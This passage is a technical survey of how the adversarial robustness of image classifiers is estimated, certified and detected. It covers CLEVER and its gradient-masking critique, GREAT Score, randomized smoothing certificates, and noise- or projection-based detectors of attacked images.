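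Siedel and colleagues propose setting each image's sampling radius to the distance an attack reached, so that no samples fall farther away than necessary. This might improve the slope estimate. But CLEVER caps its scores at the sampling radius, so no score could then exceed the attack distance, and comparing the two would no longer reveal wrong scores.

### The staircase objection

Goodfellow (2018) pointed out in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that gradient masking can conceal a model's steepness from CLEVER, just as it can conceal gradients from an attack. His example adds a layer that rounds every pixel value up to the next multiple of 1/255. An 8-bit image contains only such values, so the layer leaves it unchanged and any 8-bit adversarial example still works. For continuous inputs, however, the layer is a step function whose slope is zero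 everywhere except at the jumps.

Random points almost never land exactly on a jump, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER treats the model as constant. Its last step would then give a score of 5, the highest possible, even if the nearest error is 0.2 away.

The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow also replaced each jump with a short, steep ramp, which gives the function a finite steepest slope and meets the theory's conditions. If the ramps are narrow enough, the samples still miss them all. For a CIFAR-10 image, 512,000 samples of 3,072 values give about 1.6 billion chances to hit a ramp, so the ramps would have to take up less than about a ten-billionth of each step. Because the ramps are so steep, the true quotient would then be close to zero, while the CLEVER score would be 5.

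He also argued that finite precision makes every function on a digital computer a staircase with very small steps. Units in a network can also saturate, meaning their output flattens until the computer rounds their gradient to zero. In either case, a tester cannot tell from a high CLEVER score whether the model is robust or the method has failed.

In their reply, *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) adopted the approximate gradients that researchers had used earlier that year to break defences that mask gradients. When computing each gradient, the tester treats the rounding layer as if it changed nothing. They tested this on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet network, with two added layers that mask gradients. One cut each colour channel from 256 levels to 8, and the other applied JPEG compression. The table gives average l2 results for 100 randomly chosen images, leaving out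 any that the network misclassified.

| Target class | CW attack distance | Score, no added layer | Score, 8 colour levels | Score, JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.206 | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 |
| Random | 0.528 | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 |
| Least likely | 0.661 | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 |

With approximate gradients, the masking layers lowered the CLEVER scores by 19% to 28%, so neither layer made a network appear more robust. Approximate gradients therefore resolve the staircase example if the tester knows that the layer is there.

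The new score still isn't a lower bound on the perturbation needed to fool the defended model. Cutting a channel to 8 levels can turn a change of 1/255 in one pixel value into a jump of 32/255. The network behind the layer may therefore receive a much larger perturbation than the attacker added, so a smaller perturbation than the score suggests may cause an error. Weng and colleagues describe the score as the model's intrinsic robustness, meaning its robustness without the masking.

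They gave two answers to the concern about numerical precision. Backpropagation calculates gradients by formula instead of comparing the outputs of nearby inputs, so rounding in the outputs does not produce a staircase. CLEVER also uses the raw class scores, so saturation in the final step that turns scores into probabilities doesn't affect it. Neither answer covers units that saturate deeper inside the network, which Goodfellow had also raised.

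The two sides partly agree. Goodfellow accepted that CLEVER may give reasonable estimates if the tester knows about the masking and removes it, and Weng and colleagues describe CLEVER as a tool for network designers with white-box access. Approximate gradients can handle a known masking layer if a good substitute for its gradient exists, but someone has to find the layer first. A gradient-based attacker faces the same problem. CLEVER therefore has no advantage over gradient-based attacks in detecting masking, unlike counting errors under noise.

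### Adding curvature

The reply also introduced a second-order score, which replaces the cone with a parabola. In one dimension, let the margin be 2 and the slope at the input 1, and suppose the slope changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. At distance t the margin is at least 2 − t − t², which reaches zero at t = 1. In general, with margin γ, gradient length b at the input and greatest curvature h within the ball, the safe l2 distance is

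$$\frac{-b + \sqrt{b^2 + 2h\gamma}}{h},$$

again capped at R. The tester samples random points to estimate h and fits the same extreme value distribution. The formula needs a smooth network, so it does not cover ReLU networks.

On a smooth CIFAR-10 network, the second-order score was slightly higher than the first-order score for the runner-up class (0.026 against 0.024) and lower for a random class (0.036 against 0.049). Both scores were far below the CW attack's distances, which were 0.101 for the runner-up class and 0.264 for a random class, so accounting for curvature made little difference on average.

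*Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) uses Quad-CLEVER, a descendant of CLEVER, to predict how much computation several attack algorithms will need to make a detector miss a person. It does not present the score as a certified radius. Predicting computation is a more modest goal, because a score can rank easy and hard cases correctly even if its values are wrong as distances.

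### Scores without gradients

Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, removed the need for gradients. An image generator produces random pictures of known classes, and the model classifies each one once. The score for a picture is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}} \times \max\{\,p_{\text{correct}} - p_{\text{best wrong}},\; 0\,\},$$

where the p values are the model's outputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The model's GREAT Score is the average over 500 pictures. For one large CIFAR-10 network, the score took 0.038 seconds per picture and AutoAttack took 61.

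The formula resembles CLEVER's quotient, with a constant in place of the sampled slope. Averaging a function with outputs between 0 and 1 over standard Gaussian noise gives a function whose slope is at most √(2/π). Dividing the margin by that maximum slope gives the formula, so Li and colleagues call the score a certified lower bound on the l2 distance.

The proof does not support that claim. Its Gaussian noise is the random code that the generator turns into a picture, so the slope limit applies to changes in the code. An attacker changes the pixels, and the model can be arbitrarily steep with respect to those. For example, multiplying all of a model's class scores by 1,000 leaves the decision boundary where it was, but after softmax converts them to probabilities, almost every correct prediction has a confidence near 1 and a score near the maximum of 1.25. Undefended networks are often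 confident too. A picture with 90% for the right class and 5% for the runner-up scores 1.07, while typical adversarial distances for an undefended CIFAR-10 network are between 0.1 and 0.25.

Li and colleagues compared their scores with the CW attack on 20 images and one model, and each score was lower than the attack's result. But that model had strong adversarial training, and the comparison left out models with zero robust accuracy, for which the claimed guarantee is most likely to fail.

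The score has more support as a way of ranking defended models. Across 17 CIFAR-10 models, its rank correlation with robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.66, where 1 means identical order. Calibration, which adjusts how the model's raw outputs become confidences, raised the correlation to 0.90. But it used CW attacks on the generated pictures, so the calibrated score is no longer attack-agnostic. Li and colleagues tried four ways of converting the outputs, with a tuned scale for each, and the correlations ranged from −0.50 to 0.90. They kept the best one and reported it on the same 17 models, so the 0.90 is probably optimistic.

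*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) removes attacks from the calibration by choosing the scale, or temperature, that makes the ranking agree best with the models' accuracy on clean images. After this calibration, the correlation with robust accuracy was 0.871 on the same 17 models and 1.000 on five ImageNet models. The perfect correlation is weak evidence because it comes from only five models after tuning, and the uncalibrated score had already reached 0.900. The new temperature also raised the best ImageNet model's score from 0.545 to 0.800 without moving its decision boundary, so the score can't be a distance.

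Calibrating on clean accuracy assumes that more accurate models are also more robust. Shah and colleagues caution that this assumption holds within a family of defences but may fail across architectures. It fails for the classifier that Wong and colleagues trained on one-step examples, which was accurate on clean images but not robust at all.

Since the GREAT Score needs only the model's outputs, it also works on commercial services. Li and colleagues tested six online services that classify gender from a face, using 500 generated faces per group, and all six scored lower on faces with eyeglasses. For one of them, DeepFace, they compared the score with a black-box attack of 100 queries per image. Accuracy under the attack was 65.8% with eyeglasses and 89.0% without, and the GREAT Scores were 0.763 and 0.969. Faces with eyeglasses were more vulnerable by both measures, and the GREAT Score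 took only one query per face.

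## Randomized smoothing: a guarantee from noisy votes

The CLEVER score has to estimate a model's steepest slope, and it is wrong if the samples miss a steep region. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by changing the model. The defender adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, runs the classifier on each copy, and returns the class with the most votes. The vote shares change gradually as the input moves, even if the original classifier is jagged, and the noise strength σ limits how fast they change. The defender can therefore count the votes at one input and prove that the winner stays the same within some distance, whatever attack is used.

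The original classifier f is called the base classifier. The majority vote defines a new, smoothed classifier g:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\left(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\right), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

### From privacy to a certified radius

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, built the forerunner of this method. Differential privacy comes from database research. It adds noise to a computation so that changing one record barely changes the probability of any result. Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. Suppose that no permitted perturbation can raise the probability of any outcome by more than a factor e^ε plus a small constant δ. The top class then keeps its lead if its average score under noise exceeds

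$$e^{2\varepsilon} \times (\text{runner-up's average score}) + (1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta.$$

The factor e^ε appears twice because an attack can both lower the top score and raise the runner-up's. With ε = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and a runner-up average of 0.2, the top class needs an average above 0.57.

Lecuyer and colleagues put a small noisy network in front of Inception-v3 and produced the first certified defence for ImageNet. The combined model classified 60% of test images correctly with a certified l2 radius of at least 0.1. Accuracy on clean images fell by 8.5 percentage points.

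The privacy inequality understates the safe distance. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter derived the largest radius that the vote shares can support in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. If the winner has a share p of the votes and the runner-up has a share q, the prediction of g cannot change for any l2 perturbation smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(q)\right).$$

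If we count all the other votes as the runner-up's, then q = 1 − p and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p). For a winner with 90% of the votes, R is 1.28σ, compared with about 0.39σ from the privacy inequality.

### Why a flat boundary is the worst case

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and the defender knows only that f labels a share p of the noisy copies as A. An attacker who moves the input by δ shifts the distribution of noisy copies by the same amount. f still labels each point in input space the same way, but noisy copies become more likely to land at points in the direction of the attack and less likely to land at points in the opposite direction.

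To find the most fragile classifier consistent with the vote, imagine an opponent who chooses which points f labels B. Those points must hold a share 1 − p of the cloud before the attack. The opponent should choose the points whose probability grows by the largest factor when the cloud moves. For Gaussian noise, the factor at a point z is

$$\exp\left(\frac{\delta \cdot (z-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

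The likelihood ratio at z depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best choice of region is therefore everything beyond a plane perpendicular to δ.

Since B holds a share 1 − p before the attack, the plane lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The attack brings the centre of the cloud closer to the plane by ‖δ‖, so A's share falls to

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

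A keeps its majority as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than the certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64, and an attack of length 0.3 leaves A with at least 75% of the votes. No other classifier with the same vote at x loses more votes than this one.

The radius comes from the same formula that testers use to turn a noise error rate into a distance. It is only an estimate for the base classifier, and can be wrong if the boundary is curved, but it is a proven lower limit for the smoothed classifier whatever the shape of the boundary.

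The vote shares alone can't guarantee a radius larger than R, because the flat classifier has the same vote shares and fails just beyond R. For a particular classifier, however, the true radius can be much larger. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, the input is a single number, σ = 1, and the base classifier is wrong only between −0.61 and 0.61. At an input of 0, about 54% of the noisy copies fall outside this band and get the right label, so the certified radius is 0.1. But moving the input in either direction puts fewer copies in the band, so the smoothed classifier is right everywhere.

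### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute the exact vote shares of a neural network, so the defender estimates them from samples. The standard procedure is:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as a guess.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit on the class's true share, with at most a 0.1% chance that the true share is below the limit.
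4. If the limit is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise, abstain.

Step 2 uses fresh copies because a class may have won the first round by luck. If the guess was wrong, the second count will usually fall short of a majority and the procedure will abstain.

The uncertainty reduces the radius only slightly when the vote is moderately clear. If 90,000 of the 100,000 votes agree, the lower limit is about 0.897, and with σ = 0.5 the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.63. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) introduces a confidence interval that needs no extra runs of the network and combines the strengths of two standard ones, one better for small perturbations and the other for large ones.

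A user who needs only the prediction can take far fewer samples. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies per image, which took 0.15 seconds and gave 65% accuracy. The procedure abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 1,000 copies it abstained on 4%, and with 10,000 on 1%. An attacker can exploit abstention by choosing a perturbation just short of the true radius, which may leave the top two classes almost tied. The guarantee still rules out a wrong answer, but the model may give no answer.

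### What unanimous votes can prove

Even a unanimous vote proves only a limited radius. If all n votes agree and the permitted error probability is α, the lower limit on the true share is α^(1/n), so the radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right).$$

With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the limit is 0.99993 and the radius is about 3.8σ. The defender can't certify more than that even if the base classifier gives the same answer everywhere, so that the true radius is infinite. The number of votes needed to certify a radius R grows roughly as e^(R²/2σ²), as the table shows for α = 0.001.

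| Radius to certify | Votes needed, all in agreement |
|---|---|
| 2σ | 300 |
| 3σ | 5,100 |
| 4σ | 220,000 |
| 5σ | 24 million |
| 6σ | 7 billion |

Certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 votes took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on one graphics card. At that speed, certifying a radius of 5σ would take more than seven hours. A defender who wants a larger radius therefore raises σ, which makes the noisy images harder to classify.

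*LipNeXt* (2026) instead limits the network's steepest slope by design, which gives a certificate with no chance of error, and scales this approach to models with billions of parameters. It objects that smoothing can wrongly certify an input, typically with a probability below 0.1%, and that lowering this probability takes many more samples on top of the thousands already needed. But for a unanimous vote, reducing the probability from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of samples. The computation needed for each image is a more serious problem for any system that has to respond quickly.

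*RRISE* (2026) lists methods that reduce the computation by stopping sampling once the radius estimate is stable, using fewer samples on easy inputs, or reusing results across related classifiers. All of them still run the model on noisy copies of each input. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) instead calculates how the noise spreads through a locally linear approximation of the network and certifies almost ten times faster.

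It also reports much higher certified accuracy, such as 81.0% for l1 perturbations of size 3 on CIFAR-10, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method it lists at that size. These results need some caution because, unlike a count of actual votes, they rely on a linear approximation of the network, which does not bound what the network does.

### Results on ImageNet

An l2 perturbation of size 1.0 can change one pixel value by the full 255 steps of an 8-bit image, 100 values by 25 steps each, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of ImageNet test images at that size. Their base classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images. Training on noise is necessary because a classifier trained only on clean images often fails on noisy ones.

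Later work avoids much of this training by removing the noise before classification. A diffusion model, which is trained to remove noise, cleans each noisy copy in a single step, and an ordinary pretrained classifier labels the result. The certificate still holds because the proof applies to any base classifier, including the denoiser and classifier combined.

Denoising leaves small errors that were absent from the classifier's training images. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) used gradients to search for the noise that confused the classifier most after denoising, then trained the classifier on the denoised images. The table compares their certified accuracy with the 2019 results and gives clean accuracy in brackets.

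| l2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 74% (79%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 64% (79%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (44%) | 40% (68%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 29% (68%) |

Clean accuracy falls at larger radii because the defender uses stronger noise. The first column uses σ = 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 1 in turn. (The summary table in the 2019 paper gives σ = 0.5 for radius 2, but 100,000 votes at that noise level cannot certify more than 1.9.)

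Much of the improvement since 2019 comes from larger networks. Hedayatnia and colleagues used a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 87 million. When they fine-tuned the same kind of classifier on ordinary denoised images instead, certified accuracy was 68% at radius 0.5 and 22% at radius 3, so the new training added six or seven points. They certified only 100 images, so each image is one percentage point and gaps of this size are uncertain.

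*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) combines denoising and classification in one network. Some methods with a separate denoiser take up to 52 minutes to certify one ImageNet image with 10,000 noisy copies, because they denoise in many steps or take several votes per copy. The single network reduced computation by a factor of 85 on average relative to the diffusion-based methods it was compared with, and its certified accuracy was 5.3% higher on average.

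All these classifiers use one noise level for every image. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 votes, the certified radius cannot exceed 0.95, while σ = 1 fails to certify many images that weaker noise would have certified at a small radius. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses σ separately for each image. This is valid only if every input within the certified radius would receive the same σ, since otherwise an attacker could change the noise level. The method therefore uses a second smoothed classifier to choose σ and certifies that choice as well. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, and their error probabilities add up. The method takes about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing, and on ImageNet it improved results by 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

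### What the certificate covers

A certificate applies only to the majority vote, so a defender who certifies the vote but deploys the base classifier has no guarantee. For example, the panda photograph from the noise tests had an error only 0.024 away. If the base classifier labelled 99.9% of the photograph's noisy copies at σ = 0.08 "panda", the smoothed classifier would keep that answer for every perturbation of size up to 0.25, about ten times as far.

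Adding noise without counting votes doesn't give a guarantee either. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) perturbed attacked images before classifying them. This restored accuracy to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet against an oblivious attacker, but an adaptive attacker with unlimited steps drove accuracy to zero. They found that such defences offer almost no robustness to adaptive attacks unless the network saw the perturbations during training.

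The certificate for a smoothed classifier holds against an adaptive attacker who knows the network and σ, provided that the attacker cannot predict the noise draws. But it shows only that the prediction is stable, and a stable prediction can be wrong. It also covers only perturbations up to the stated size in the stated norm. Rotating an image slightly can change its pixels by a large l2 distance, so an l2 certificate may not cover the rotation. *Position* (2025) states in its subtitle that certified robustness does not yet imply model security.

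Smoothing also reduces accuracy on clean images. The ordinary ResNet-50 that Dziedzic and Krishnan tested classified 76% of ImageNet images correctly. The smoothed ResNet-50 classifiers of Cohen and colleagues reached 67%, 57% and 44% at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

### High dimension

Gaussian smoothing is much weaker against l-infinity perturbations, which can change every pixel value at once. Changing all d values by ε gives an l2 norm of ε√d, so the certified l2 radius must be at least that large. For ε = 8/255, the required radius is 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet. With 100,000 votes, a radius of 12.2 needs σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range of a pixel value. An l2 radius of 3 on ImageNet covers l-infinity changes of only about 2/255.

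Other kinds of noise don't remove the problem. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) proves that, for noise drawn independently for each pixel, the largest certifiable l-infinity radius shrinks as 1/√d, and that Gaussian noise is about as good as possible. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) prove that if any noise distribution certifies a fixed l-infinity radius for every base classifier, its typical noise on 99% of the pixels must grow as √d. They conclude that the noise will eventually drown out the image.

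For the l2 norm, the radius formula does not contain d. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) gives an upper limit on the l2 radius that includes a factor of 1/√d. This factor multiplies the radius of a ball that holds a given share of the noise, which is about σ√d for Gaussian noise. The √d terms cancel, leaving a limit of about 5σ in any dimension. The l2 radius therefore shrinks only if the defender has to reduce σ as images get larger.

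Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images tolerate more noise. If an image doubles in width and height, the base classifier can first average each block of four pixels, which halves the noise. The defender can then double σ and certify twice the radius without losing accuracy. Their results fit this argument. At radius 1.0 they certified 37% of ImageNet images but only 22% of CIFAR-10 images, although ImageNet has 49 times as many input values and 100 times as many classes.

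Averaging also makes the l-infinity limit less severe for images. Averaging a 224 by 224 image down to 32 by 32 reduces the noise from σ = 3.2 to σ = 0.46. Certifying a radius of 8/255 on ImageNet is then about as hard as on small images, rather than impossible. It is still hard, because all 100,000 votes would have to agree at that noise level.

Smoothing doesn't need to find adversarial examples, so it avoids another objection based on dimension, that random noise is an inefficient way to find them. The smoothed prediction changes only if another class overtakes the winner, so the defender only has to estimate the winner's share of the votes. With 100,000 votes, that estimate is accurate to within half a percentage point, whether the input has two values or 150,528.

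The objection does apply to large radii. To certify more than 3.8σ, the defender has to show that the classifier errs on fewer than about seven noisy copies in 100,000, so rare errors matter. Multilevel splitting estimates rare error rates with little computation, but Cohen and colleagues did not use it because it appeared to lack formal high-probability guarantees. High dimension also makes the base classifier's task harder. At σ = 0.5, it has to recognise the object in an ImageNet image despite noise with an l2 norm of about 194, while the certified radii are between 0 and 1.9.

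## Detecting attacked images with noise and random projections

Randomized smoothing uses noisy copies of an input to protect a prediction, whereas a detector uses them to decide whether to accept the input. The detector compares the unchanged classifier's response to the input with its responses to randomly perturbed copies, and rejects the input if the difference looks unusual.

A detector's detection rate is the share of attacked images it rejects, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean images it rejects. A stricter threshold raises both. Many papers therefore report the AUC, which is the chance that the detector gives a random attacked image a higher score than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

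DeepFool and the CW attack search for the smallest change that makes a model misclassify an image, so they leave the image just past the decision boundary, where small noise often returns it to its original class. Clean images usually lie farther from the boundary and keep their class under the same noise.

### Fifty noisy copies

Huang, Wang and Wang (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Detection by Random Perturbations*, built a detector on this difference. For each image x, it works as follows:

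1. Run the classifier on x and record the predicted class c and its confidence F_c(x).
2. Add fresh Gaussian noise η to x 50 times and run the classifier on each copy.
3. For each copy, compute the relative drop in confidence in class c:

$$r = \frac{F_c(x) - F_c(x+\eta)}{F_c(x)}.$$

4. Summarise the 50 drops by 17 quantiles, from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile in steps of five points.
5. Pass these 17 numbers to a small trained classifier, a support vector machine, which scores how likely the image is to be an attacked one.

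If confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.6, for example, r is 0.33. The detector makes 51 queries per image and needs only the classifier's output scores, so it works with any model, which is why Huang and colleagues call it model-agnostic. It is not attack-agnostic, because the support vector machine learns from clean images and examples made with a particular attack.

The choice of 50 copies follows from a calculation about how often noise crosses the boundary. If each copy has a probability q of returning to the original class, the chance that at least one of m copies does so is

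$$1 - (1-q)^m.$$

When q = 1/m, this chance is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. For m = 50, q is 2%, which corresponds to a flat boundary 2.05σ away. Fifty copies are therefore enough to produce a crossing more often than not if the boundary lies within about 2.05σ of the attacked image. Using a thousand copies takes 20 times as many queries and extends this range only to 3.09σ.

Huang and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the boundary passes through the clean image and its distance from the attacked image is the full length of the perturbation. With σ = 0.05, their calculation covers perturbations up to an l2 length of about 0.1. Their CW examples on CIFAR-10 averaged 0.29, yet the detector caught nearly all of them. The boundary must have been much closer to the attacked images than to the clean ones, as expected when an attack stops as soon as it succeeds.

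A single crossing hardly affects the detector's input, though, because the 90% quantile excludes roughly the five largest of the 50 drops. More than 10% of copies have to cross before the quantile reflects the crossings, which requires a boundary within 1.28σ. The detector probably also relies on copies that lose confidence as they approach the boundary without crossing it.

The table gives AUCs for three attacks, with the results for Feature Squeezing in brackets. Feature Squeezing is an earlier detector that compares predictions before and after simplifying the image, for example by blurring it.

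| Test data | Iterated gradient sign | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.986 (0.997) | 0.995 (0.995) | 0.998 (0.995) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.928 (0.897) | 0.984 (0.898) | 0.957 (0.916) |
| ImageNet | 0.919 (0.461) | 0.910 (0.898) | 0.869 (0.827) |

A detector with a high AUC can still miss many attacks at a tolerable false-alarm rate. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught about 77% of CW examples with 5% false alarms. Retraining the image classifier on noisy images raised this to 98.7%, because its predictions on clean images became steadier. Retraining also lowered ordinary accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points, and it removes part of the method's appeal, since users of someone else's model often cannot retrain it.

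Huang and colleagues trained the detector on the iterated gradient-sign attack and tested it on CW examples. The detection rate fell only from 98.7% to 95%. The signal therefore carries over between attacks, at least when the attacks aren't designed to evade the detector.

### Changes in log-odds

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) found in *The Odds are Odd* that noise does not usually restore an attacked image's correct label. As they added more noise, the probability of the original class rose faster than that of any other alternative, but on average it never became the highest. They therefore looked for scores drifting towards one particular class.

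Let y be the predicted class, z another class, and f the classifier's raw scores. The log-odds of z against y are f_z(x) − f_y(x), which is negative because y has the highest score. Noise changes them by

$$g_{y,z}(x,\eta) = \big[f_z(x+\eta) - f_y(x+\eta)\big] - \big[f_z(x) - f_y(x)\big].$$

Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so the method subtracts the mean change for that pair on clean images and divides by the standard deviation. It averages the result over many noise draws and flags the image if the average exceeds a threshold for any class z.

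For example, suppose a classifier gives an image a score of 10 for "cat" and 7 for "dog", and the average scores under noise are 8.5 and 8. The log-odds of "dog" against "cat" have risen from −3 to −0.5, an increase of 2.5. If clean cat pictures show an average increase of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4, the increase for this image is five standard deviations above average. The detector rejects the image and can also output "dog" as the likely true class.

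Against ordinary PGD with changes of up to 8/255, the test caught 99.1% of attacked CIFAR-10 images on a large network, with 0.2% false alarms. On five ImageNet networks attacked with changes of up to 2/255, it caught at least 99.6%, with at most 1.9% false alarms. A second stage, trained on attacked images to recover the right label, gave 92.7% accuracy on the attacked CIFAR-10 images.

Roth and colleagues describe their basic test as completely attack-agnostic, since only the second stage learns from attacks. But the basic test did slightly worse on l2 attacks, catching 91.6% of CW examples with 4.8% false alarms, and they suggested that calibrating on l2 instead of l-infinity perturbations would help. If so, the test is not entirely independent of the attack, because its results depend on which attack is used for calibration.

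They also measured the average l2 distance from the images to the nearest boundary, which was 0.27 for clean images and 0.37 for attacked ones. PGD had pushed the attacked images across the boundary and farther from it than the clean images were, so closeness to the boundary cannot explain why the test worked on PGD.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) splits the statistic into two parts to explain why attacks raise it. The first is the other class's average lead over the predicted class on the noisy copies, which is large if the prediction is unstable. The second is the predicted class's lead on the image itself, which is large if the classifier is overconfident. The CW attack leaves images near the boundary, so the prediction is unstable. PGD keeps raising the wrong class's score until it runs out of steps, so the classifier is overconfident.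 Either condition makes the statistic unusually large.

A result in *Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) supports this explanation. In one setting, the paper adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to pixel values that run from −1 to 1, then clips the result to that range. About 92% of the values end up at either extreme, so a noisy copy retains almost nothing of the image. The log-odds test still caught 96.9% of the attacked images with a 1% false alarm rate. At that noise level, the test can hardly be measuring how stable the prediction is, and it is probably detecting the abnormal scores of the attacked image itself.

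### Stability combined with closeness

There tend to be misclassified images close to a clean image, but random noise rarely produces one. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) tests for both properties. Its detector adds Gaussian noise to the image and measures the total change in the class probabilities. It also counts the PGD steps needed to change the prediction, once when PGD targets a randomly chosen class and once when it can move towards any class except the original prediction. The detector rejects the image if the change or either count is too large.

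The step counts are meant to catch attackers who adapt to the noise test. Yu and colleagues showed that an attacker can make an image stable by including the expected change under noise in the attack's objective. After about 100 steps of this attack on an ImageNet network, the noise test could no longer separate attacked images from clean ones. But the attacked images had moved deep into the wrong class, and PGD needed many more steps to move them out of it.

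When the attacker didn't know about the detector and could change each pixel value by up to 0.03, the detector caught 97.6% of PGD examples and 98.1% of CW examples on ImageNet, with 5% false alarms. The step counts take much longer to compute than the noise test, which took 0.07 seconds per clean ImageNet image. The whole procedure took about 5 seconds, most of it spent on the search for any other class.

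Yu and colleagues' own adaptive attack included a term for each of the three tests and allowed changes of up to 0.1, which are often visible. Its learning rate determined which test it evaded. At a low rate, the noise test alone caught 58.5% of the PGD-based examples and the count towards a chosen class caught 20.5%. At a rate ten times higher, the two tests caught 6.6% and 72.4%. Yu and colleagues concluded that an attacker who improves on one test must do worse on the other.

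On ImageNet, the combined detector caught at least 49% of attacked images in every setting with 20% false alarms, and at least 26% with 10% false alarms. On CIFAR-10, the worst case was 37% with 20% false alarms, and Yu and colleagues advise against using the detector there. Their CIFAR-10 network tolerated noise only up to σ = 0.01, a tenth of the ImageNet network's limit, so even its predictions on clean images were unstable under noise.

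### Random projections of internal activations

Drenkow and colleagues apply the randomness inside the network instead of adding noise to the image. The network's last layer before the output represents each image as a list of numbers, its activations. In one of their networks there are 512. The detector averages the activations of some clean images of each class to get a prototype for that class, and then treats each new image as follows:

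1. Multiply the image's activations by a random matrix that reduces them to 16 numbers, and do the same to every prototype.
2. Find the prototype nearest to the image among these shortened lists, and record its class as a vote.
3. Repeat with other random matrices, eight in total.
4. Flag the image if the share of votes for the most common class is below a threshold.

Unlike the support vector machine, this detector learns only from clean images, as few as 400 in the main experiments. The threshold can also be set using these images, for instance by choosing a tolerable false-alarm rate. The method needs access to the network's activations, so it is not model-agnostic, but it takes only one query per image and a little arithmetic.

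Drenkow and colleagues justify the projections with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that a random projection roughly preserves the distances among a set of points if it keeps enough dimensions. For an image and ten prototypes, the version they cite requires about 77 dimensions to keep every squared distance within 50% of its true value. Sixteen dimensions are too few for this guarantee, but the detector needs some distortion, because if the projections preserved distances exactly, all the votes would agree and it would have nothing to measure.

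In 16 dimensions, a typical distance changes by about 18% from one projection to the next. This is rarely enough to change the vote for an image much closer to one prototype than to the others, but it often changes the vote for an image about equally far from two. In 128 dimensions the typical change is 6%, and votes agree more often for attacked images too. Consistent with this, the AUC for PGD fell from 0.964 with 16 dimensions to 0.918 with 128 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.957 to 0.779 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The CIFAR-10 AUC rose with the number of projections, from 0.770 with two to 0.964 with eight and 0.980 with 32.

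Across three networks and six attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the AUC ranged from 0.92 to 0.98. Two competing detectors, which Drenkow and colleagues modified to learn only from clean images, scored between 0.30 and 0.79. Part of this gap came from the small calibration set. With ten times as many clean images, one of the competitors reached 0.83 to 0.90 on CIFAR-10.

The method was weaker on harder tests. On mini-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the AUC was between 0.74 and 0.79 for the five gradient-based attacks, even with 32 projections and 2,000 clean images. When the attacker aimed for a particular class on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.86 to 0.89 for most attacks and about 0.52 for the one-step attack, which is close to guessing. The experiments excluded all clean images that the network misclassified. Such images probably lie between prototypes too, so the false-alarm rate in practice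 could be higher.

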